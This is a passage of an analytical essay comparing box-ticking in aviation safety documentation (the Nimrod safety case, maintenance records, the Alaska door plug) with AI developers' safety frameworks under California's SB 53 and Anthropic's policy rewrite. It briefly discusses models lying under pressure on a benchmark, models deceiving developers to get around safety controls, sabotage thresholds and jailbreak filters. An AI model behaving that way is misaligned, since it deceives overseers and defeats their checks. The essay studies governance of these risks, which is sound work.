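| Disproportion | Costs out of scale with the risks |
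| Ignoring age | An aircraft described as designed, not as it had worn |
| Compliance only | A mechanical exercise that tended to give the answer the customer wanted |
| Audits of process | Auditors who checked how people had produced the case, not whether it was right |
| Self-fulfilling prophecy | Arguments that the aircraft was safe instead of a search for ways it might not be |
| Not living documents | Cases that sat on a shelf after approval |

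Most of these applied to the Nimrod. Staff at its home base had no part in writing the safety case, and very few knew it existed. The complete version was available on only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site.

The tenth item matters most for anyone who relies on audits. An auditor who checks process asks whether the team held its meetings, used the approved format and obtained the right signatures. The Nimrod safety case might have passed much of such an audit with H73 still open. At the earlier inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove train crash, Major Holden, a former railway inspector, complained that auditors "tended to chase paper trails" and seldom asked whether the safety case was adequate.

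Pennington recognized the pattern from the inquiry he had chaired into a 2005 outbreak of E. coli in South Wales, which infected 157 people, mostly schoolchildren. The butcher responsible had a written hygiene plan that listed a physically impossible cooling speed for meat and did not cover the handling of bought-in products, where the fatal errors occurred. Environmental health officers inspected the shop and did not notice these flaws.

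Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases. He called them invaluable when people use them properly, and recommended that the military write its own, shorter ones. Sujan et al. (2016), who reviewed safety cases in six British industries, similarly suggest that hospitals might benefit more from using them to explain risks than to prove to a regulator that risks are acceptable. Judging safety cases by their best-known failure would also be a mistake. In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, Wilkinson objects that a paper by the American safety engineer Nancy Leveson gives too much space to the Nimrod and too little to research that favors safety cases.

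### Budget cuts, and a dispute about when they began

The people responsible for the Nimrod were also short of time, but most of it went to work other than safety paperwork. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, a chapter of Haddon-Cave's report, describes years of reorganization after a 1998 defense review. The ministry's logistics organization had to cut its costs by 20%. The RAF lost its chief engineer post and its flight safety inspectorate. George Baber, the head of the Nimrod project team, had to deliver savings and support two wars with an aging fleet. Haddon-Cave concluded that, as a result, Baber gave the safety case too little attention.

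In July 1998 an official review team warned that the Nimrod force had too few people and declining experience. Notes of a meeting that September describe the warning as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". The people at the meeting gave little weight to what crews said, and nobody cited a completed form as proof that the team was wrong. Those who later wrote the safety case also gave little weight to what crews said.

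Some critics think Haddon-Cave got the history wrong. An unsigned web page, *The validity of the Nimrod Review (2009)*, traces the decline to an RAF supply policy developed in 1987 and says he ignored evidence of it. It argues that Baber should have inherited a continuously maintained safety case, and that by commissioning one he did more than his predecessors. A related page, *Airworthiness delegation*, accuses Haddon-Cave of blaming innocent officers and protecting those responsible for the policy. Both pages are openly partisan, but the 1998 team reported overstretched crews before the cuts Haddon-Cave describes could have had much effect, which suggests that at least some of the trouble predated them.

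In *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, the aviation consultancy Aerossurance makes the narrower criticism that Haddon-Cave listed the imposition of "business" principles among the parallels between the Nimrod and the loss of the space shuttle Columbia without, it thinks, justifying this well. Haddon-Cave himself rejected the coroner's accusation that the ministry had a "cavalier approach to safety", and the coroner's recommendation to ground the fleet until the ministry had made certain repairs. He blamed structure, culture and procedure instead of indifference.

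These disputes matter more for deciding who deserves the blame than for the account of the safety case. It contained the same false statements, and the same people signed it, whether the cuts began in 1988 or 1998.

### How mechanics depart from the manual

The Nimrod's mechanics could have told the people who wrote its safety case about leaking couplings and missing insulation. Research on civil aviation suggests that ordinary maintenance records can also differ from what mechanics know and do.

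McDonald, Corrigan and colleagues (2000), in *Safety management systems and safety culture in aircraft maintenance organisations*, studied four maintenance organizations and asked technicians about a task they had recently done. Of these technicians, 34% said they had not followed the official method. Common reasons were that they knew a better or quicker way. The researchers described a double standard in which managers expect technicians to follow every procedure and finish on time, and technicians meet both demands by using their own methods and signing for the official one.

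This survey counts departures from the manual on ordinary days, which accident reports usually do not. If one job in three departs from the manual and the jobs are independent, an investigator who examines five jobs done before a crash has an 87% chance of finding at least one departure, even if no departure contributed to the crash.

But departures from procedure can do harm. Hobbs and Williamson (2002), in *Unsafe acts and unsafe outcomes in aircraft maintenance*, surveyed more than 1,300 Australian mechanics and found that those who broke procedures more often were more likely to have been involved in incidents affecting the quality of the work. Some of this relationship may arise because people who are frank about one kind of lapse are also frank about the other. In *An Overview of Human Factors in Aviation Maintenance*, Hobbs (2008) reports that over 30% of licensed Australian engineers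 admitted signing off a task before it was complete, and that more than 90% had done a task without the correct tools or equipment.

A signature on a maintenance record can hide two kinds of departure from procedure. An engineer may sign for work that isn't finished, or may finish it, perhaps well, using his own method instead of the manual's. For example, a manual might tell mechanics to remove a pump to replace a seal, but experienced mechanics might reach the seal with a bent tool and sign that they followed the manual.

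The records show that everyone followed the manual, so if the shortcut works, the manufacturer never learns that its procedure takes two hours longer than necessary. If the shortcut damages one seal in a hundred, engineers investigating the leaks will see those records and look for a fault in the seal. Michael Power would call this decoupling, because the audited system no longer matches the real work. A manager who receives complete records and punctual aircraft has little reason to ask how the work was done.

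A mechanic who departs from the manual but signs for the official method is complying defensively if he does so mainly to avoid trouble. He may still be thinking about the hazard. Some of the mechanics who departed from the manual were probably using more judgment than those who followed it, and the record concealed this.

### The door plug that nobody recorded opening

On January 5, 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 as the plane climbed through about 14,830 feet after leaving Portland, Oregon. The panel was a *door plug*, which fills an opening in the fuselage that some airlines use as an exit. Eight of the 177 people aboard had minor injuries, and the crew landed safely.

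Four bolts should have kept the door plug from sliding upward. The US National Transportation Safety Board's final report, *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug* (2025), found that all four were missing before Boeing delivered the aircraft. The plug moved up by fractions of an inch on earlier flights until it came free. Michigan Public (2025) reported that, according to investigators, one bolt could have prevented the accident.

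Boeing factory workers opened the door plug on September 18, 2023, to repair rivets beside it, and someone closed it the next day, according to AvGeekery's *Alaska Airlines Flight 1282 NTSB Report*. The job was much like a repair in a maintenance hangar. Boeing required workers to create a *removal record* whenever they disturbed an installation that inspectors had already accepted. The record would have listed the parts they took off, the tasks needed to restore them and the inspections to follow. Nobody created one, so no inspector checked the closed plug.

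Nobody experienced with door plugs was on duty when workers opened the plug or when they closed it. No staff member said they knew who had opened it, and investigators could not establish who closed it without the bolts. The people who closed it might have done so correctly from memory, but a removal record would not have depended on that. A photograph taken at Boeing shows the closed plug with its hardware missing, so an inspector who knew to look could have seen the problem.

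This case is the strongest evidence in aviation against treating records as mere paperwork. However, the board also found that Boeing's instruction for removing parts lacked "clarity, conciseness, and ease of use". Compliance problems had been on record for at least ten years, and Boeing's corrections, which the FAA accepted, did not work. On-the-job training in creating the records was also insufficient. A critic of safety clutter would recognize creating the record as an essential step that workers missed partly because Boeing had made the instruction hard to follow. The remedy would be a shorter instruction that still requires the record.

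The FAA had not noticed the pattern. According to the board, the agency's systems for planning audits and keeping records could not identify recurring problems. An auditor who found one missing removal record could treat it as a single lapse, get Boeing to correct it and close the file. Someone had to compare ten years of findings to see that the instruction itself was failing.

In February 2024, seven weeks after the door plug came off, an expert panel appointed by the FAA published its review of Boeing's safety culture. Congress had ordered the review in response to the 737 MAX crashes, and the panel had been working since early 2023. It did not investigate the door plug accident, but it found that Boeing's safety management procedures and training were complex and kept changing, which confused employees. It also found a disconnect between senior managers and the rest of the company on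 safety culture, and heard doubts about whether employees could report problems without retaliation. The panel relied on documents, surveys and interviews, so its findings can't show why a particular crew skipped a particular record, but they make it less likely that the accident was one careless worker's mistake.

### Which records supported judgment

The missing removal record would have prompted an inspector to check a specific set of bolts, even if the person who filled it in did not understand the hazard deeply. The Nimrod safety case gave a general conclusion, that the aircraft was acceptably safe, to people who already believed it and did not plan to check. A removal record can fail if people skip it or sign it falsely, but a document like the Nimrod safety case can fail even when everyone completes it on time.

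The Nimrod's other records were more like the removal record and included information about leaks, but managers did not monitor the trend or analyze the history of duct failures. In November 2004, while the safety case was still being written, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call". Consulting the mechanics' entries could have corrected the safety case's claim that leaks were improbable.

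Even the safety case contained one useful warning. BAE Systems had marked H73 "open", which showed that someone still had to assess the fire risk from the duct. The project team could have sent an engineer to inspect the bay. Instead, it changed the rating to "tolerable" on grounds that Haddon-Cave called manifestly inadequate, so readers of the file no longer had a reason to check.

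## Whether AI developers already treat their safety frameworks as box-ticking

The Nimrod's project team had to judge the hazards of an aircraft that the air force already wanted to fly. AI developers are in a similar position when they assess a model they want to release, and they also write the rules for the assessment. Since January 1, 2026, California has required the largest developers to follow the rules they write.

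### What developers must document

The California law is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53. It covers developers whose models took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, and puts the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, these large developers must publish and comply with a safety framework that describes their approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessments, the security of unreleased models and the risks of using models inside the company. A developer must explain how it defines its thresholds, but decides for itself how capable a model has to be to reach one.

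The framework is one of four kinds of document. The National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) is the source for the incident-report deadlines.

| Document | When | What a large developer must include |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Review at least once a year; publish any material change within 30 days | Its approach to the ten subjects, and a justification for each material change |
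| Transparency report | Before or at the release of a new or substantially modified model | Intended uses and restrictions, summaries of catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and how far outsiders took part |
| Summary of risks from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses | Any assessment of catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, sent to the state's Office of Emergency Services |
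| Incident report | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury | Critical safety incidents, such as unauthorized access to a model's weights or a model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls |

The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that it remains legally unclear what counts as a developer violating its own framework.

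New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. The act also requires safety frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. WXXI News reported in October 2026 that it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law that adds yearly independent audits, but most of its requirements do not begin until 2028.

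The EU's AI Act puts legal duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. Developers can show that they meet these duties by signing a code of practice. Stelling and colleagues explain that signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria for risk management. Those criteria should make a framework with little substance harder to defend than it is in California, although officials still have to judge whether each framework meets them.

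### Why the duty rewards a thinner document

Suppose two developers each test their models every four months for the ability to help someone make a biological weapon. One has promised in its framework to test every three months, and the other has promised to test "as appropriate". Only the first has broken the law, although the public is equally safe with either. The first company's lawyers would probably suggest removing the three-month deadline from its framework.

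Developers' safety frameworks differ in whether they set a schedule for testing. Stelling and colleagues found that Anthropic and the Korean company Naver had committed to testing at fixed intervals, while seven of the twelve frameworks they read contained little or nothing about how often the company would test.

A framework that requires little also reduces what a developer must disclose in its other documents. When a large developer releases a model, it must summarize the risk assessments it made under its framework. If the framework does not require a particular test, the developer can run that test and apparently leave an unfavorable result out of the summary, as long as what it does publish is not misleading.

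The fine alone is too small to explain much. Anthropic's revenue was reportedly nearing $20 billion a year in early 2026, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. At that rate, the company took in $1 million about every 26 minutes. A developer would probably worry more about being publicly accused of breaking a safety law and having its internal emails investigated.

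A developer that removes a promise from its legal framework must tell the public why within 30 days. It therefore has the most to gain from keeping the framework short in its first version, when there is no earlier one to compare it with.

Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, a campaign group that monitors AI companies' safety policies, told Fortune (2026) that the law requires very little. He described the requirement as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and then be honest about it. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who has since joined OpenAI, has argued that the lack of detailed requirements may be a strength because the technology changes too fast for lawmakers to define the best standards. Supporters of principles-based regulation made much the same argument about banks.

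The law's defenders also see it as a way to collect evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes a bargain in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and government bodies check their claims. The report accepts that California still needs to strengthen outside assessment. Until it does, the state will have little to check when a company's framework is short.

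### xAI's limit on lying

Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, describes four cases in which developers tested the limits of their own frameworks. The group wants binding standards that companies do not write themselves, so the companies' replies deserve attention. A developer's conduct can be classed as a breach if its own framework forbade it, or as a narrow reading if the developer chose the interpretation that demanded least of it. It can be classed as formal satisfaction if the developer met the wording without doing much about the hazard, or as reasonable judgment if a careful outsider with the same facts could have made the same decision.

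In the first case, Elon Musk's AI company xAI published a safety framework in August 2025 with an unusually clear limit. According to Gallagher, xAI could not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to give false answers. A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. The company replied that the limit did not apply because it had designed the model for coding.

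Gallagher mentions no exception for coding models. If the framework contained none, xAI breached it, though not illegally, because SB 53 had not yet taken effect. The reply is partly reasonable, since a model that only suggests lines of code has few chances to mislead anyone about the news. But coding models increasingly carry out tasks on their own, and a programmer who relies on a false report that a test passed may ship a broken program. If xAI thought coding models should be exempt, it could have included that exemption in the framework a week earlier.

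xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49%. Gallagher calls this an honesty rate but presumably means the rate of lying, since she puts it just below the limit. On a test of 1,000 questions, chance alone can move a score near 50% by about three points either way, so 49% is hard to tell apart from 51%. This release looks like formal satisfaction. There is no evidence in her account that xAI adjusted the model or the test to get under the limit, but a model that lies almost half the time under pressure is hardly much safer than one that lies slightly more than half the time.

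### OpenAI and an "ambiguous" requirement

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026. It was the first model the company had rated High in cybersecurity under its voluntary Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project said this rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. OpenAI acknowledged on page 29 of its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

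OpenAI defended itself by calling the wording "ambiguous". It said it had meant the safeguards to apply only if a model was also capable of long-range autonomy, the ability to work on long tasks without supervision. Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, who write about AI safety, examined the wording and concluded that it was not ambiguous. A company spokesperson told Fortune reporter Nolan (2026) that OpenAI was "confident in our compliance" with SB 53 and similar laws.

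OpenAI's reading would make the safeguards depend on whether a model has long-range autonomy, which OpenAI itself says it has no robust way to evaluate. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked this ability, because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. A cautious developer would apply the safeguards until it had a good test.

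In OpenAI's favor, it described the gap in its own report and rated the model High as a precaution, according to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). A company going through the motions could more easily have rated the model lower. It is safest to say that OpenAI read its framework narrowly. Whether the release also breached the framework depends on what the disputed sentence means. Drafting flaws like this are common, but OpenAI resolved this one in the way that let it release the model. It could have first rewritten the sentence and defended the change in public.

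The California attorney general's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws. A week later, Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026) reported that Attorney General Rob Bonta was building an AI accountability program. A court would have to decide whether OpenAI's interpretation was correct, and no independent body can settle such a dispute before a release.

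### Google's updated Deep Think

On February 12, 2026, Google released an update to Deep Think, a Gemini 3 mode for hard problems. The updated version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. In its safety framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

The Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations. A Google spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When the group asked again, Google added that it had run further safety evaluations and found nothing that should stop the launch. Seven days later, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate report. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro all along.

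The two scores may exaggerate the change, because they compare the updated Deep Think with the standard Pro model, not with the earlier Deep Think. A gain on abstract puzzles also doesn't necessarily make a model more useful to someone building a weapon. Still, Google had promised to respond to a gain in performance, and its first answer was about which model Deep Think used. That was a narrow reading of the promise, because a mode that lets users do more with the same model changes the risk.

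Google's second answer may support a more favorable classification. If the further evaluations were thorough, the company kept its promise to test, and its decision to release may have been reasonable. Outsiders can't tell without seeing the evaluations. If Gallagher's inference is right, however, Google's first answer was untrue, which matters more than how the company interpreted its framework.

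SB 53 does not clearly settle when a modified model needs a new report. A developer must publish one when it releases a substantially modified model, but the developer also explains in its framework how it decides whether a model has changed enough to require one. A developer that defines "substantially modified" narrowly will have fewer reports to write.

### Anthropic's two documents

Anthropic had followed a Responsible Scaling Policy since 2023. Just before SB 53 took effect, it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. Anthropic said the new document would cover compliance with SB 53 and other legal requirements, while the older policy would remain voluntary and reflect what the company believed best practices should be, even where they went beyond the law.

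The compliance framework covers the main subjects, including cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI, loss of control and the protection of model weights. Gallagher objects that it defines levels of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. Stelling and colleagues, who had no part in the dispute, had to choose whether to grade this framework or the voluntary policy, and they chose the policy because they considered it "more comprehensive".

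When Anthropic announced the document, it said SB 53 would prevent companies from quietly abandoning transparency practices later. But its more detailed commitments were in its voluntary policy, which the law does not require it to follow. Two months after the announcement, it removed its pledge to pause unilaterally from that policy, though it published a long explanation.

This is formal satisfaction and a mild form of defensive compliance, since Anthropic openly acknowledged that it wrote the shorter document to meet legal requirements. Having a separate document for the law may even protect the voluntary policy. If the voluntary policy had been legally binding, lawyers would have had a reason to weaken every promise in it, and staff would have lost a place to write down what they thought the company should do. The voluntary policy is still partly subject to the law, because the ban on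 misleading statements covers how a developer manages catastrophic risk in general. Anthropic might therefore violate the ban by falsely claiming to have followed the policy.

OpenAI now has two documents as well. On May 28, 2026, it published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit the new laws. OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and included internal practices that go beyond legal requirements. If the sentence in dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex applies only as an internal practice, a similar dispute in future might not be about the law.

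Compliance work did not visibly draw anyone's attention away from a hazard in any of the four cases. xAI, OpenAI and Google each wanted to release a model, and each interpreted its own text in the way that allowed the release. Competition explains this well enough without supposing that paperwork distracted them. The two-document arrangement is a better example for critics of compliance, because the law seems to have produced an extra document without much changing how either company handles risk.

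### Grading twelve frameworks

Four cases chosen by a campaign group can't show how common such behavior is. Stelling and colleagues, who worked at the research group SaferAI, more systematically graded the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria. They drew the criteria from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped them into four areas: identifying risks, analyzing them, treating them, and governing the whole process. One researcher scored the first three areas and another scored governance, then two more checked all 780 scores. Scores ranged from 0% for a criterion that a framework did not mention to 100% for one that it handled in an exemplary way.

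Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, just ahead of OpenAI at 33%. Cohere scored lowest, at 8%, and the median was 18%. The researchers meant the standard to be aspirational, so a low score does not mean a company is behaving recklessly. They disclosed that SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

The most worrying result for this subject is that the frameworks hardly address hazards that nobody has listed in advance. Nine of the twelve scored 0% for commitments to look for unknown risks, and the others scored no more than 10%. In an early version of its framework, OpenAI included a dedicated effort to find new categories of risk and acknowledged that its list was almost certainly incomplete, but its written commitments on this point have since become weaker.

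Eight companies scored 10% or less on risk culture, which includes whether employees think about risk in their daily work. The chipmaker NVIDIA scored highest, at 75%, for passages about building risk awareness into engineers' work and holding regular safety drills. xAI scored 50%, partly for writing that it might survey employees about future developments in AI.

Some frameworks became vaguer while the researchers were studying them. Between February and August 2025, xAI replaced "would" with "may" throughout its framework and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Google DeepMind had named three internal councils that would review its decisions, but replaced them with an "appropriate governance function". It had also defined one threshold as roughly doubling the pace of AI research compared with 2020 to 2024, but changed this to "substantially accelerating" research,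 which has no exact cutoff.

These changes could reflect lessons learned, and a company may strengthen its practices while simplifying its text. But neither company clearly explained its changes, so outsiders could not tell whether they were improvements or retreats. SB 53 now requires developers to explain such changes, at least in the document they use to comply with the law.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine companies on more than their safety frameworks. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks, collected evidence up to June 3, 2026, on 37 indicators in six areas. Seven experts each graded the areas they knew about. On the American grade scale, where an A is worth 4.0, Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

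Grades for safety frameworks alone ranged from B- for Anthropic to F for DeepSeek and Mistral, neither of which had published one. Reviewers complained that few thresholds were quantitative, that independent oversight was weak, and that OpenAI's leaders could override their safety advisory group. These complaints resemble SaferAI's partly because the institute used SaferAI's indicators and much of its evidence for this area, so the two studies are less independent than they appear.

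Neither group could verify what happens inside the companies. The Future of Life Institute had to assume official reports were truthful, and warned that its method may undervalue safety culture. Gallagher cites the same gap in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, where Bengio and colleagues found that the effectiveness of safety frameworks remained uncertain and outside assessments of compliance were still limited.

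### How grades can reward box-ticking

Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company could score 54% by adopting the strongest provision its peers had written for each criterion. They used this to show that better frameworks are possible. It also means a company at the median could triple its score by copying the best passages, without changing its tests or safeguards.

The researchers listed this among their study's limits. They graded whether a commitment was present, not whether it was any good, so a threshold set too high to catch anything dangerous could still earn points. Amazon received the highest score, 74%, for its measures against theft of its models, after filling almost three pages with details such as the names of encryption standards. Those details may well describe excellent security, but a grader can't tell from the document alone.

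A developer's rating depends heavily on what evidence the graders consider. The SaferAI study gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, but AI Lab Watch, which also considered evidence outside the frameworks, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. xAI earned its 50% for risk culture from a text published in August 2025, but in 2026 the Future of Life Institute found no evidence that the company had a meaningful safety team.

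The institute's own index partly has the same problem. One of its indicators is whether a company filled in the institute's survey, which a well-staffed communications office can do whether or not the models are safe. But the index did compare documents with conduct in one area, whistleblowing. Reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba handled whistleblowers in ways that did not match their written policies, a mismatch Michael Power would call decoupling. They criticized Meta most sharply, for enforcing an agreement that stopped a former employee from criticizing the company.

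A more detailed safety framework earns a developer higher ratings but also exposes it to more legal risk. A developer can avoid this tradeoff by writing two documents, a detailed one to be rated and a vaguer one that is legally binding. Anthropic, for example, ranked first in the SaferAI study for a policy that SB 53 does not bind it to follow.

### Signs that a framework has become a form

If AI developers treat their safety frameworks as box-ticking, the signs may resemble those in other industries. The oil companies' spill plans contained copied text about walruses, and the Nimrod's safety case reached the conclusion everyone expected.

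| Sign of box-ticking | What outsiders have seen at AI developers | Why they can't be sure |
|---|---|---|
| Copied text | The frameworks cover similar risks but differ widely in detail, which suggests little wholesale copying | Companies may share good ideas, and SB 53 asks how they use industry best practices |
| Conclusions that never change | Google first applied its old evaluations to the updated Deep Think | Google said it had also done new ones |
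| Tests chosen because the model can pass | xAI's Grok 4.1 Thinking scored one point under the limit | Only internal records could show why a company chose a test or a limit |
| Limits removed after a model exceeds them | xAI's final framework dropped draft thresholds that Grok 4 had exceeded on cyber tests the month before | The old thresholds may have been badly set |
| Reports that alter no decision | Anthropic held back its Mythos model, which is evidence against this sign | Developers rarely publish the decisions they considered and rejected |

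In 2026 Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of previously unknown software flaws and wrote working attacks for them, according to the Future of Life Institute. Anthropic judged it too dangerous to release without strong restrictions, and in June released a successor with safeguards. A company that treated its tests purely as a formality would have released Mythos. It is less clear whether Anthropic's safety framework mattered, because executives who watched a model break into every major operating system might have held it back without a written policy.

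Developers' choice of tests is harder to assess than their response to the results. The index's reviewers noted that none of the companies had run a human uplift trial on the flagship model under review. In such a trial, some people attempt a dangerous task with the model's help and others without it, which measures the hazard more directly than a written quiz does. A developer might skip the trial because it fears the result, or because trials are slow and expensive and a new model will have replaced this one before the results arrive.

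Outsiders also see little of how developers use models internally. OpenAI was the only company to disclose how its external testing related to internal use, and it said external testers had finished only after a period of broad internal use. Under SB 53, developers send summaries of their assessments of the risks from internal use to the Office of Emergency Services, so state officials, but not the public, can check whether the conclusions ever change from one quarter to the next.

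Developers may also remove trade secrets and sensitive security details from the documents they publish. They must describe what they removed and keep the full versions for five years. An investigator who obtained those versions could compare them with the company's emails and test logs from the same weeks to find out whether anyone had read the assessment before the release.

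## Whether fixed commitments or discretion distort risk judgment more at AI developers

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced a safety policy built on fixed commitments with one that leaves most decisions to its own judgment. The employee who led the rewrite said the old commitments had put pressure on the company's assessments of its models. Critics answered that a company free to decide case by case would find it even easier to reach the conclusion it wanted.

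### The policy before February 2026

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 to deal with dangers that did not exist yet. Anthropic promised to apply stricter safeguards if a model reached a capability threshold, and to pause if the company could not do so in time.

One threshold was the ability to significantly help someone with basic technical training make a chemical or biological weapon. A model that reached it needed AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, including filters that block dangerous questions and answers, and protections against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined and hoped to define them later. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic still called the policy a "public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

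*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, which Williams and Freund wrote for GovAI, an AI governance research organization, traces an exception to the promise through successive versions of the policy. At first, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency. From the second version on, it could lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards, but it would have to acknowledge the danger and press the US government to act.

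Anthropic activated ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 without knowing whether its models had crossed the threshold. The models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic (2026) calls this a "zone of ambiguity". A long laboratory trial that the company supported also produced ambiguous results.

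### What version 3.0 put in its place

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | What every developer should be able to argue strongly |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps people with basic training make known types of chemical or biological weapons | Keep ASL-3 protections or better | Individuals and small teams are not significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
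| AI helps expert teams make new weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19 | Extend those protections to more uses and advise policymakers on early detection | The same for well-resourced groups, probably with security that can resist state hackers |
| AI has the access and ability to commit sabotage with catastrophic results | Describe its models' abilities, its monitoring and the risk in public reports | AI systems will not carry out such sabotage |
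| AI can automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams | Complete a list of security and testing projects, and publish reports that outsiders review | Neither users, employees nor the models themselves are likely to cause a catastrophe |

Anthropic says it cannot commit to the right-hand column unilaterally. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It still promises to delay in two situations involving models in the table's last row. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The second is when every competitor that has one, or soon will, can show strong safety measures and Anthropic's own are weaker.

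Two new kinds of document replace the old promises. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public goals with target dates, which Anthropic says are not hard commitments. A risk report, due every three to six months, assesses the overall danger from Anthropic's public models and any internal models that pose significantly more risk. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer approve each report. Outside review is required only if a report covers a model in the last row and Anthropic has removed information readers need to judge the report's conclusions. The change had little effect on Anthropic's obligations under California law, because its legal commitments were already in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework.

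### Karnofsky's account from inside

Holden Karnofsky led the rewrite. In 2023 he helped METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, develop the idea of such policies. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and began pushing for the change the next month. He is partly criticizing his own idea, but he also has an interest in defending his employer's new policy.

Some of his warnings apply to rigid commitments in general. Safety-minded employees do much of the work that a policy creates, so a demanding requirement with little benefit can take them away from more important problems. People who find a requirement unreasonable may also work hard to satisfy its exact wording while neglecting its purpose.

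He gives no figures for either effect, but Anthropic's own records contain an example of the first. Its original policy called for a full round of testing every three months, a schedule it relaxed in October 2024. In the changelog to version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic explains that the schedule had forced teams to put frequent tests ahead of more comprehensive ones and better methods. Teams had finished one round three days late because they were improving how they drew out the model's abilities (Anthropic, 2026). The effect is small, and the company reporting it wanted a looser schedule, but it is crowding out in the strict sense because a commitment to frequent testing made the tests less thorough.

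Karnofsky saw a similar effect in security, where the ASL-3 standard led Anthropic to concentrate on a few measures, especially limits on how much data can leave its systems at once. Model weights are very large, so these limits make them slow to steal. He considers this focus a reasonable bet but worries that Anthropic put too little effort into the many dull improvements that would protect it against a wider range of attacks. Employees also disagreed about what the standard meant. Some thought it required protection against even sophisticated colleagues with authorized access, which Karnofsky thinks was unrealistic in the time available.

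His most serious complaint concerns the next level of safeguards. People understood it to require protection against hackers backed by governments, and he saw no way to achieve that within about two years except by pausing development, possibly for years, or by restricting models so heavily that the effect would be similar. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could therefore have badly damaged the company, and he thought it would do the public little good. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the dangerous abilities, or that safeguards would be ready in time. He does not think Anthropic made unreasonable calls, although someone under that pressure is poorly placed to tell whether he gave in to it.

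Karnofsky also believes Anthropic would not have become as good at resisting jailbreaks (ways of phrasing a request that get around a model's safeguards) about chemical and biological weapons without something very like the old policy. Researchers had to build the filters, and engineers had to run them cheaply on every relevant product. Others had to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, decide who deserved an exemption, and make sure that partner companies ran the same filters. Many of these people had other priorities. A public goal that leadership supported gave them a reason to cooperate, and the Responsible Scaling Officer met regularly with the departments to coordinate the work.

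Anthropic's 2025 report explaining why its ASL-3 safeguards were adequate also helped. Karnofsky, who worked on it, says that writing it revealed where the safeguards were weakest. When someone later proposed loosening a filter, colleagues often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update. The Nimrod safety case had no such effect, because hardly anyone who worked on the aircraft knew it existed.

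He is unsure whether the resistance to jailbreaks was worth the effort, but he concludes that a public goal works best when it is both ambitious and achievable. The jailbreak goal met that test, unlike the goal of reaching the next security level.

### What it costs to declare a threshold crossed

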